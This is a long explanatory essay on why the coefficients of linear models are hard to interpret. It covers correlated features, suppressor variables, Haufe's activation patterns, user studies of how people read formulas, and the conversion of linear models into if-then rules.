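Huber and colleagues raise the more serious concern that a penalty may suppress a cause and keep one of its effects. Suppose a model predicts lung disease from how much patients say they smoke and how yellow their fingers are. If many patients understate their smoking, the stains may be the better predictor, and the lasso may drop smoking. The model would still predict well, but a patient who took it as advice would clean their fingers instead of quitting smoking. The unpenalised coefficients wouldn't identify the cause either, but dropping a feature makes the error harder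 to notice because the cause no longer appears in the formula. Huber and colleagues argue that choosing which features to suppress requires causal knowledge of the field. Sharma and colleagues also see feature selection as the way forward for physics, but they leave open which method works best.

### Principal components and whitening

Another approach is to transform the features so that they are uncorrelated. Principal component regression uses the eigenvectors as new features and usually drops those with small eigenvalues. For height and arm span, it would keep the sum, which one could call body size, and discard the difference. The model would then explain 31 per cent of the variance instead of 41.

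With many features, it is harder to tell what each component measures. In *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, each component mixed all 276 features, and the component that varied most was almost unrelated to how far particles moved. A set of 60 features chosen for their physical meaning worked better. Predictions from two components had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.86 for predictions from all 60 features. The researchers could identify one of the two components as a measure of how tightly the surrounding particles were packed. Each component is itself a weighted sum of features, so Kovalerchuk's question about what a sum means also applies to the components.

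Whitening also produces uncorrelated features, but it keeps each one as close as possible to an original. Petiton, Grigis and colleagues applied it to brain scans in *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening* (2026). They used logistic regression with a ridge penalty to distinguish people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia from healthy people. The 280 features were the volumes of grey matter and cerebrospinal fluid in each of 140 brain regions. They whitened the features in pairs, matching each region with its counterpart in the other hemisphere and each grey matter volume with the fluid volume in the same region. After fitting the model, they converted the coefficients back to the original features.

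Accuracy stayed about the same. The area under the ROC curve, which is 50 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect classification, went from 76.4 to 76.2 per cent for bipolar disorder and from 81.7 to 81.0 per cent for schizophrenia. For bipolar disorder, the ranking of brain regions moved closer to the findings of large meta-analyses. For schizophrenia, some important regions rose in the ranking, but overall agreement with the meta-analyses was not statistically significant. Petiton and colleagues attribute this to differences between brain atlases.

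Whitening probably does not make coefficients more stable. Fully whitening height and arm span produces new features with coefficients of 0.62 and 0.17, which are both positive and have no variance inflation. But the new version of height is 2.59 × height − 1.88 × arm span, which no longer measures a person's height. Converting the coefficients back to the original features gives 1.28 and −0.72 again, because whitening, like a change of units, does not change the model's predictions.

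Whitening can therefore affect the converted coefficients only through the penalty. Ridge regression on the original features mainly shrinks the difference between the coefficients of height and arm span. On fully whitened features, it shrinks their sum and difference by the same proportion, so α = 0.1 gives 1.17 and −0.65 after conversion, and most of the difference remains. The brain results are consistent with this. In the schizophrenia model, the coefficient of the right pallidum, a structure deep in the brain, rose from 0.261 to 0.311, while the left pallidum dropped out of the seven largest coefficients. On average, the largest coefficients also varied more between fits after whitening. The new ranking's agreement with earlier research is a reason to take it seriously, but it doesn't show that the coefficients are stable.

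### Treating correlated features as a group

In *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, Min Tsao (2018) proves that ordinary least squares can accurately estimate the average of the standardised coefficients in a strongly correlated group, even when it cannot accurately estimate the individual coefficients. For height and arm span, the average is 0.28, and its standard error is less than a sixth of either coefficient's.

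Tsao illustrates the result with a well-known data set on the heat that 13 batches of cement give off as they harden. The features are the amounts of four ingredients, which form two pairs with correlations of −0.82 and −0.97. Within each pair, more of one ingredient usually means less of the other, so Tsao reverses the sign of one before averaging their coefficients. The four coefficients have standard errors between 14 and 39, and only one is more than twice its standard error. The averages for the two pairs are 14.7 and 17.9, with standard errors of about 1.5.

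The average also describes a more realistic change. Tsao argues in *A group-based approach to the least squares regression for handling multicollinearity* (2018) that strongly correlated features are likely to rise together by similar amounts, so the effect of raising one alone has little practical importance. Tsao recommends keeping or dropping the whole group, which avoids the lasso's arbitrary choice between similar features. However, the model then doesn't show which feature in the group matters, which a doctor would need to know if only one of them could be treated.

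Units matter again when the group contains different kinds of quantity. For features that are not standardised, Tsao proposes a weighted average of the coefficients, where each weight is the feature's spread divided by the total spread of the group. That total is in centimetres for height and arm span, but for height and body weight it would add centimetres to kilograms, so the result would depend on the choice of units. Standardising first avoids this but, as in Dawes's sums, treats one standard deviation of any feature as equal to one standard deviation of any other.

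## How an uninformative input can receive a large coefficient

A coefficient can mislead a reader even when it is perfectly stable. Suppose people weigh their cats by standing on a bathroom scale with the cat and then again without it. The first reading, x₁, is the weight of the person plus the cat, and the second, x₂, is the weight of the person alone. A linear model then predicts the cat's weight without error:

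cat's weight = 1 × x₁ − 1 × x₂

Suppose a person holding a cat weighs 74.5 kg (x₁) and the person alone weighs 70 kg (x₂). Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives the cat's weight, 4.5 kg. If heavy and light people own cats of the same average size, x₂ alone carries no information about the cat's weight, but its coefficient is as large in magnitude as that of x₁. x₂ is a suppressor variable, which gets its coefficient only because it cancels noise in x₁. Both readings are in kilograms, so mixed units don't cause the large coefficient.

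### Why more data does not help

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the general form of this example. One sensor records a brain signal s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Let s and d be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The covariance with s is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With unlimited data, least squares finds the coefficients that satisfy

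2b₁ + b₂ = 1

b₁ + b₂ = 0

which are b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1. A model with x₁ alone explains half the variance in s, and adding x₂ raises this to 100 per cent.

The usual checks for multicollinearity would miss the problem, because both features have a variance inflation factor of only 2. Standardising the features still leaves x₂ with a large coefficient (−1, compared with 1.41 for x₁). The lasso sets the coefficient of x₂ to zero only when the penalty is strong enough to cut the explained variance to 44 per cent, so an analyst who chose the penalty for accuracy would keep x₂.

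The uninformative feature can even have the largest coefficient in magnitude. If each owner steps on the scale with their cat twice, and each reading has a small random error, least squares gives each reading a coefficient of about 0.5 and the owner's own weight a coefficient of about −1. The owner's weight still has the largest coefficient after standardising, because people's weights vary far more than cats' weights.

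### From brain recordings to a general claim

Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart and then read its coefficients as a map of the brain regions involved. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. In their two-sensor example, non-zero coefficients on both sensors show only that at least one of them picks up the signal. They stress that such coefficients are not estimation errors, since filtering out noise requires them.

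Stefan Haufe's group later turned this warning into a criticism of interpretable models in general. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, imagine a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex receives a coefficient, and a doctor who sees it may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk. Wilming and colleagues write that such examples "refute the widely accepted notion" that linear models are easy to interpret, and propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

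To test existing methods against this standard, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images. Each image was 8 by 8 pixels and belonged to one of two classes. The signal that distinguished the classes was in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class was in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. The upper right corner therefore corresponded to x₂. They used five signal strengths and trained logistic regression on 800 images from each data set. At the highest strength, the models classified almost all the remaining images correctly.

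They then compared the coefficients with the importance scores of more than a dozen methods, including LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions become when one feature's values are shuffled. They measured how well each method separated pixels that contain the signal from pixels that don't, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing). LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, and SHAP did moderately well. The activation pattern, a remedy that Haufe's group had proposed in 2013, came close to 1 at the highest signal strength.

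The benchmark favored the activation pattern because it defines importance as association, which is what the pattern measures. A method meant to describe the model can reasonably highlight the upper right corner, since the predictions would be worse without it. In the two-sensor example, shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 4. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves for a similar problem that the suppressor's permutation importance is above zero whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

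Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, found less cause for concern. They took recordings from electrodes in the brain of one epilepsy patient and added an artificial signal to between 2 and 38 of the 38 usable channels. Linear classifiers produced false positives only when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and channels without the signal seldom ranked among the top ten. The two-sensor example suggests why. If the standard deviation of the disturbance were a tenth of the signal's, the standardised coefficient of x₂ would be a tenth as large as that of x₁. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that coefficients can sometimes be trusted as a guide to the signal, but that it is hard to tell when.

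### The activation pattern

The remedy of Haufe and colleagues is to turn the model around. They call an ordinary linear classifier a backward model, because it works back from the measurements to the signal. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in each measurement. Let ŝ be the output of the backward model, b its coefficients and x its features, all with averages of zero. The forward model is

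x = aŝ + ε

where a has one entry for each feature and ε is noise that is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over all cases removes the noise term:

Cov(x, ŝ) = a × Var(ŝ)

Since ŝ is the sum of the features multiplied by their coefficients, Cov(x, ŝ) equals Σb, where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the features. This gives the activation pattern:

a = Σb ÷ Var(ŝ)

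For the two sensors, Σb is (2 × 1 − 1 × 1, 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = (1, 0). The output equals s, which has variance 1, so a is also (1, 0). The pattern correctly shows that x₁ contains the signal and x₂ does not.

Haufe and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 64 channels. The coefficients of an unpenalised model had a correlation of 0.44 with the true map of the signal, and those of a model with a ridge penalty had a correlation of 0.76. The activation patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Neuroscientists still use the method. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, applies the formula to classifiers trained on connections between brain regions.

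The formula assumes that the forward model is linear and, if the backward model has several outputs, that none is a linear combination of the others. The pattern accurately maps the real signal only if the backward model has extracted that signal well. For example, a lasso model of the two sensors with coefficients of 0.8 and −0.7 leaves some of the disturbance in its output. Its pattern is (1.38, 0.15), so x₂ appears to contain a little of the signal. If two signals tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight channels that record only the other.

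For ordinary least squares, as Haufe and colleagues point out, the pattern adds nothing to computing each feature's covariance with the outcome. Each entry is that covariance divided by a number that is the same for all features. In the earlier example of height and arm span, whose correlations with energy use were 0.6 and 0.5, the pattern is 1.46 and 1.22. Arm span has a negative coefficient but a positive pattern entry, so the pattern doesn't show that, for two people of equal height, the model predicts lower energy use for the one with longer arms.

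Units matter here too, because each entry has the unit of its feature divided by the unit of the output. An entry of zero is zero in any unit, but the other entries can only be ranked on a common scale, as with coefficients.

Whitening is only a partial alternative. Fully whitening the two sensors gives coefficients of 0.89 and −0.45, so x₂ now counts half as much as x₁. It still counts because the whitened x₂ includes some of x₁, and therefore some of the signal. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of reducing the correlation between features with 16 explanation methods. Three of the five raised average scores almost to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds, but the benefit varied widely between explanation methods and types of model.

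### PatternLocal

A neural network has no single set of coefficients to convert, because its output responds differently to the same feature in different cases. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the activation pattern to such models with a method called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one case, such as the one LIME produces. It then calculates a pattern from real training data, giving more weight to cases closer to that one.

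Gjølbye and colleagues use an example with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class depends on whether s₁ × s₂ is positive. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so a local linear approximation almost always gives x₃ a non-zero coefficient. They prove that PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero, but their proof uses the covariances of the whole data set. Within a very small neighbourhood of equal width in every direction, the features are almost uncorrelated, and the pattern would again be nearly proportional to the coefficients.

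In tests on images of simple shapes, PatternLocal generally did better than established explanation methods. But when the shapes could appear anywhere on a correlated background, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. A harder test used brain scans with artificial lesions, which a neural network had to classify as compact or irregular. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the importance each method assigned would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance, and how much of it lay outside the lesions. Lower is better on both measures. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, adds up how the output responds to each pixel as a reference image gradually changes into the actual one.

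| Measure | PatternLocal | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, all scores | 0.166 | 0.171 | 0.101 |
| Distance, scores above 0.9 only | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.166 |
| Share outside lesions, all scores | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| Share outside lesions, scores above 0.9 only | 0.827 | 0.976 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal has the shortest distance only when low scores are left out. Even then, 83 per cent of its importance lies outside the lesions, partly because it scores whole patches of the image, which do not follow their outlines. Integrated Gradients places a smaller share outside the lesions on average, but its results vary greatly from scan to scan. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the adjustable methods on scans whose lesions they knew, which a doctor could not do with real patients.

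### Whether the coefficient is wrong

The coefficient of −1 for the person's weight correctly describes the model. If the person puts on a 2 kg coat for the second weighing only, the estimate for the cat falls by 2 kg. Anyone who uses the method should know this, but the activation pattern of (1, 0) does not show it.

The coefficient does reflect a real pattern in the data. Among people whose first reading is 75 kg, the heavier ones have the lighter cats, so x₂ helps predict the cat's weight once x₁ is known. But it would be a mistake to conclude that heavy people in general have light cats, because the coefficient describes how the model uses x₂ together with x₁, not how the weights of people and their cats are related in the world.

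Haufe's group replies that correlated features do not change one at a time. If a person eats a 1 kg meal before both weighings, both readings rise by 1 kg and the estimate stays the same. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful, for example when debugging a model, but they think analysing a model also requires looking at the distribution of its data. In the cat example, each side is right about a different change. The coefficient is enough to work out the effect of the coat, but working out the effect of the meal also requires knowing how the two readings are related.

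Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, complain that people rarely state which interpretations they think linear models and other supposedly interpretable models support. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, define it as a formal problem and only then design methods to solve it. For the cat example, it is easy to write down which number answers which question:

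| Question | Answered by | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the prediction change if only this reading rises by 1 kg? | Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| How much higher is this reading, on average, when the prediction is 1 kg higher? | Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |
| How much heavier does the cat get if this reading rises by 1 kg because of a coat? | Knowledge of how scales work | 0 | 0 |

The same distinction matters for a model that ranks job applicants and has a non-zero coefficient for sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that such a model may be using a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, such as a test score. The coefficient alone can't show which. But it is enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether the model would score a man and a woman with otherwise identical records differently.

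Suppressor variables show that a large coefficient in a linear model doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is associated with the outcome. Linear models could still be easier to interpret than other models, and Haufe and colleagues concede that simplicity can make some interpretations easier.

A suppressor's coefficient can also make sense to an expert, even when the inputs have different units. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model has to correct for age by giving it a negative coefficient. If the coefficients were 1 for blood pressure and −0.5 for age, the exchange rate between them would be 0.5 mmHg per year. When age fully accounts for the irrelevant variation in blood pressure, this rate is how fast normal blood pressure rises with age, and a doctor can check it against measurements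 of healthy people.

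## What people can work out from a linear model

Algebra can't show whether doctors who see a model's coefficients would think to check them. Several groups of researchers have tested how people use linear models, mostly with members of the public. People can use a small formula, but they make many mistakes, and seeing the coefficients sometimes worsens their judgement.

### A measure of comprehension

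Kovalerchuk and colleagues reject the common view that interpretability has no mathematical definition, and offer the test by Muggleton and co-workers as one. For a model P and a population S, comprehensibility is

C(S, P) = the average accuracy with which people from S use P to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again

The new cases are a random sample from the area that the model covers. Take the hospital kitchen that sends the larger menu to every man whose estimate is above 1,600 kcal. A test would let the cooks study the Mifflin-St Jeor equation for a minute, take it away, and ask which menu a man of 80 kg, 170 cm and 50 years should get. (He should get the larger one, because his estimate is 1,617.5.)

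The definition is relative to a population, so nutritionists can find an equation comprehensible even if their patients don't. Kovalerchuk and colleagues trace the idea to Donald Michie, who set a stricter standard in 1988, that people who learn from the model should do better than people who study only the training data. Testing that requires a comparison group without the model. Most experiments on linear models leave the formula on the screen, which makes the task easier than the one in the definition.

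### Apartment prices

In the largest experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to predict the sale prices of apartments in New York. Most participants had the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. For some participants the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used all eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients as well as its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. The two models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

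In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then moved on to 12 new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature formula made the smallest errors in guessing its predictions, while those who could see the eight-feature formula made the largest, doing worse than people who saw no coefficients.

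The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People could use it even though its inputs have different units, and they also seem to have remembered it. In a pilot study, participants estimated each apartment's price before the model appeared on the screen. Those who had seen the two coefficients for earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did. This is close to Muggleton's test, because participants couldn't see the formula when they made their estimates.

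Seeing the formula did not help people catch its mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. In the model, each bathroom added as much to the price as 350 square feet. The two extra bathrooms therefore added as much as 700 square feet, nearly the size of the whole apartment, and the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, although anyone who worked out the comparison would probably have distrusted the prediction. This happened again in a second experiment with 750 new participants.

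The model's error could be predicted from its formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that they designed the apartment by using the coefficients to find where the model would go wrong. They knew what to look for, but for participants, a visible formula seems to draw attention away from the apartment itself. In a third experiment, all the participants estimated every price before they had seen any model, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients disappeared. In a fourth, the disadvantage appeared only among people who had not read a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

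On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. On average, they would have done better by accepting either model's predictions.

### Alice, Bob and the S-shaped curve

The apartment model's coefficients are in dollars, like its predictions. In logistic regression the coefficients are in log-odds, while the prediction that people see is a probability. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, illustrate the difficulty with Alice and Bob, whose risks of some bad outcome are 0.10 and 0.25. The model counts anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Both want to know what happens if one of their features rises by one unit, and both learn that its coefficient is 1.61. Since e to the power of 1.61 is about 5, their odds are multiplied by 5:

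| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds before | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Odds after | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| Risk after | 0.357 | 0.625 |

Alice's risk rises by 0.257 and Bob's by 0.375, and only Bob becomes high-risk. Both would have had to do the calculation to learn this from the coefficient.

Dervovic and colleagues propose to replace the S-shaped curve with a straight line that has flat ends:

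risk = ½ + log-odds ÷ 5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

A linearised additive model replaces the logistic curve with a line made of three straight pieces, and there is a proof that no other such line comes closer to the curve in squared error. The model needs no new training. Dividing each coefficient by 5.2 turns it into a change in probability, so a coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, and one more unit of that input adds 31 percentage points to anybody's risk unless the risk reaches the cut-off.

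Dervovic and colleagues add 0.31 to the original risks and get 0.41 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. The linearised model actually starts from slightly different risks, 0.08 and 0.29, so it gives 0.39 and 0.60. Either way, only Bob becomes high-risk. With a threshold of 0.5, the original and linearised models always agree on who is high-risk, because both give exactly 0.5 when the log-odds are zero.

The linearised model rounds every risk below about 7 per cent down to zero and every risk above about 93 per cent up to 100 per cent. On credit and bankruptcy data, linearising reduced the area under the ROC curve by no more than about 0.003. But on data from the loan company Lending Club, about 80 per cent of the predictions from two of the linearised models were exactly 0 or 1. A lender who charges more for a 6 per cent risk of default than for a 1 per cent risk could not use those predictions.

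Dervovic and colleagues tested whether the straight line helps by sending a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their employer, JPMorgan Chase, and analysing the answers of 36. Each question showed the coefficients of a two-feature logistic model and of its linearised version, along with one input and both models' outputs for it. Participants had to say which way each output would move, and by roughly how much, when one feature changed.

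Participants were right more often about the linearised model than about the logistic model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 3 to 16 percentage points for the direction of the change and 23 to 50 points for its size. When asked how large the change was for the logistic model, they most often chose "don't know". But only 13 people said the linearised model was easier to use, while one preferred the logistic model and most chose neither.

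The participants did not know what kinds of model they were looking at. Anyone who assumed that a coefficient adds directly to the output would have been right about one model but wrong about the logistic one. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing logistic coefficients without explanation will mislead people, including professionals, but weaker evidence that professionals can't interpret a model they know to be logistic.

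### Sums compared with trees

Kovalerchuk's group prefers rules to sums, and two experiments compare rules and sums directly. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person was given a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all with yes-or-no outputs. For each model, they calculated the output for one input, then said what it would be after a small change to that input.

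| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time on each task. If everyone who couldn't work out the original input guessed, about 27 per cent worked it out for logistic regression, compared with 54 per cent for the tree. On that task, the difference between logistic regression and the neural network was too small to be reliable.

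Arithmetic probably explains much of the gap. The tree required only comparisons, while the logistic regression worksheet required people to multiply numbers such as −218 by 0.2, add the products and then raise 2.7 to a power. The last step was unnecessary, since the answer is "yes" whenever the total is at least zero.

In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted a neural network's verdicts on wines or mushrooms, each described by six real attributes. The explanation they saw was a linear model's coefficients, a decision tree, or a random alternation of the two. It was visible in some trials and hidden in others to test memory.

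People were right about 78.7 per cent of the mushrooms and 74.8 per cent of the wines when they could see the decision tree, but only 63.9 per cent of each when it was hidden. Hiding the linear model's coefficients made no significant difference. People working from memory were right about 72.3 per cent of the wines if they had learned the coefficients, which was better than those who had learned the tree. When people could see the explanation, though, those with the coefficients were right about only 65.6 per cent of the mushrooms, which was worse than those with the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest this is because the mushroom data are less linear and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

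By Muggleton's definition, a sum can be more comprehensible than a set of rules, at least for data that suit a sum. The study's design weakens that conclusion. Every group received an explanation, and everyone saw the network's output after each prediction, so people may have remembered the outputs instead of the coefficients. The researchers also excluded another 300 people who failed the comprehension questions, so the scores are probably higher than the general public's would be.

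Participants then had to change one attribute to flip the network's classification. For wines, those given coefficients succeeded in 43.6 per cent of trials and those given trees in 26.8 per cent. In preliminary interviews, one student described how to calculate the change by division. The total had to fall by 290 and the coefficient for height was 90, so height had to fall by a little over 3.

Other students in the interviews remembered only the signs of the coefficients and looked at a bar that showed whether each value was high or low for that attribute. This shortcut avoids the problem of units, because a bar near the top of its range looks the same in grams and in milligrams. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of their participants' reasoning to compare the strategies. In its simulations, the shortcut was correct for 73.3 per cent of the wines and rough arithmetic for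 48.1 per cent. For mushrooms, arithmetic did better, at 62.7 per cent against 52.8 per cent.

Their explanation is that the wine data contain larger numbers, which are harder to add mentally. If so, a unit that produces smaller, rounder numbers would make the same model easier to use. But these results are for simulated people. One student also remembered a mushroom coefficient as minus 500, which is not a small number.

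### When every input is a word

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested a logistic regression that classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake from the words they contain, so its features are all of one kind. During the participants' training, one group of 25 people saw each review's words highlighted according to their coefficients, while a control group saw no highlighting. Both groups could edit the reviews and watch the model's confidence change.

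People who saw the coefficients predicted the model's verdict correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for the control group and 50 per cent by chance. The highlighting appeared only after each prediction, so the experiment tested what people had learned. However, they had seen the coefficients for only a few words at a time, never the complete formula.

The coefficients were more useful for changing the model's verdict. While the highlighting was visible, people reversed the verdict on 36.7 per cent of reviews, compared with 8.2 per cent in the control group. On test reviews without highlighting, the two groups reversed about the same number of verdicts, but people who had seen the coefficients lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 in the control group. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5 per cent level,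 although the interval they report, −0.2 to 6.0 points, includes zero.

A linear model helped people to manipulate a neural network's predictions. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate the network, then showed people the linear model's coefficients and a list of the words with the largest ones. On test reviews, these people reversed the network's prediction 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.4 per cent for people without an explanation, but they were no better at guessing the prediction beforehand. Knowing which words raise or lower a prediction is apparently easier than adding up their effects.

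### Whether mixed units make a model harder to use

None of these experiments varied the mix of units while keeping the number of features the same. The apartment study comes closest, but its eight-feature model differed from its two-feature model in several ways. The larger model combined counts, an area, a time, a sum of money and distances, while the smaller one had only a count and an area. The larger model also had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, because that number is correlated with bedrooms and bathrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some people thought the negative sign was a mistake. Any of these differences could have made the larger model harder to use.

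Their second experiment divided prices and maintenance fees by ten to match the rest of the United States. It also divided every coefficient by ten except the one for the fee, which stayed the same because it is in dollars per dollar. The results hardly changed, but the experiment rescaled the numbers for every participant and kept the same mixture of inputs.

People coped well with bathrooms and square feet, but many failed with Slack and colleagues' inputs, which were letters without units, and with Arora and colleagues' words. Mixed units don't prevent people from using a small formula, and they aren't the only source of difficulty. Comparing these studies is risky, though, because their tasks differ so much.

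These studies also tested the public, students and AI practitioners, whereas Kovalerchuk's objection concerns experts such as doctors. Other recent work does little to address this. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes a study of 25 people reading plots of additive models, but the questions about the new type of model came first and had their own warm-up. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a language model, rather than a person, answers numerical questions about printed equations. Such tests can't replace tests on people, who find arithmetic harder, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that language models can bypass the explanation they are supposed to use.

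A direct test would keep the arithmetic identical and change only the labels. One group would get the Mifflin-St Jeor equation for men. The other would get an electricity bill in pence:

bill = 10 × daytime use (kWh) + 6.25 × night-time use (kWh) − 5 × solar power sold (kWh) + 5

All three inputs are now in kilowatt-hours. A household that uses 70 by day and 175 by night and sells 30 owes 1,648.75 pence, the same number as the 30-year-old man's resting energy use in kcal. Both groups would study their formula briefly, then work out new cases from memory. Since bills are more familiar than metabolism, a third group should get a formula for an unfamiliar total with inputs of one kind, such as a machine's wear score based on temperatures at three points.

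Asking people to find a planted error would be more revealing. If the second coefficient in each equation were 62.5 instead of 6.25, night-time electricity would cost more than six times as much as daytime electricity, which most people would notice. In the energy equation, one centimetre would count as much as 6.25 kg, and people may not know whether that is reasonable. Kovalerchuk's argument implies that they would miss the error more often there. If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, a study would need about 375 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 64 to 54 per cent.

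The experiment should include nutritionists as well as the public. If nutritionists found the error in the energy equation as reliably as other people found the one in the bill, knowledge of the field would make up for the lack of a common unit.

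## Replacing the weighted sum with rules

If a weighted sum of unlike quantities means nothing to an expert, one solution is to keep the linear model for prediction but explain its predictions without the sum. Kovalerchuk and colleagues propose converting the model into if-then rules that give a range for each feature in its own unit. Because no rule adds kilograms to centimetres, the conversion turns what they call a quasi-explainable model into an explainable one.

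### Turning a line into a staircase

Take the hospital kitchen that sends the larger menu to men whose estimate is above 1,600 kcal. For men aged 30, the Mifflin-St Jeor equation puts the boundary at

10 × body weight + 6.25 × height = 1,745

On a graph of weight against height, this is a straight line that falls from 74.5 kg at 160 cm to 55.75 kg at 190 cm. The method replaces it with a staircase. Each step covers a band of heights and has one weight limit, which here is the line's value in the middle of the band. With three steps and a heaviest expected weight of 120 kg, the larger menu goes to men who fit one of these rules:

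| Height | Body weight |
|---|---|
| 160–170 cm | 71.4–120 kg |
| 170–180 cm | 65.1–120 kg |
| 180–190 cm | 58.9–120 kg |

For each new case, software shows only the rule that applies. The man of 175 cm and 70 kg would learn that he gets the larger menu because he is between 170 and 180 cm tall and weighs at least 65.1 kg. A nutritionist can check this rule against measurements of similar men without thinking about coefficients.

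The rules and the formula sometimes select different menus. A man of 178 cm and 65 kg has an estimate of 1,617.5 kcal, so the formula gives him the larger menu, but the rules give him the smaller one because he is just under the weight limit for his height band. The limit drops by 6.25 kg at 180 cm, so a 60 kg man gets the larger menu under the rules if he is 181 cm tall but not if he is 179 cm. The estimates for those two heights differ by only 12.5 kcal, and both are below 1,600.

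### How the rules multiply

With 10 cm bands, the staircase is up to 3.1 kg away from the line. Reducing this to 0.5 kg takes 19 rules. Adding a feature takes even more rules. If the kitchen serves men from 20 to 60 years old, each rule also needs an age band, and keeping the error within 3.1 kg takes five height bands and eight age bands, or 40 rules instead of three. A grid with k bands for every feature except the last needs kⁿ⁻¹ rules for n features. With nine features and ten bands, that is 100 million rules.

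Kovalerchuk and colleagues admit that the set of rules can be quite large, but point out that software can generate each rule when a case needs it. That works for explaining single predictions. To check the model as a whole, they suggest that a user pick validation cases at random and judge whether the rules for those cases make sense. A nutritionist could read all the rules if there were only 40, but if there were millions, a random check would mostly cover common kinds of patient and could easily miss a bad rule for a rare one.

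Fung, Sandilya and Rao had described a similar remedy 15 years earlier in a patent application, *System and method for feature identification in digital images* (2005). They complained that a sum above or below a threshold is "completely non-intuitive to human experts". They also had a commercial reason to want rules, because the US Food and Drug Administration had indicated that it might require less of diagnostic software that could explain its conclusions.

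Their method does not use a fixed grid. It first rescales the features to run from 0 to 1, reversing some of them so that all the coefficients are positive, and writes the boundary as

a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ = 1

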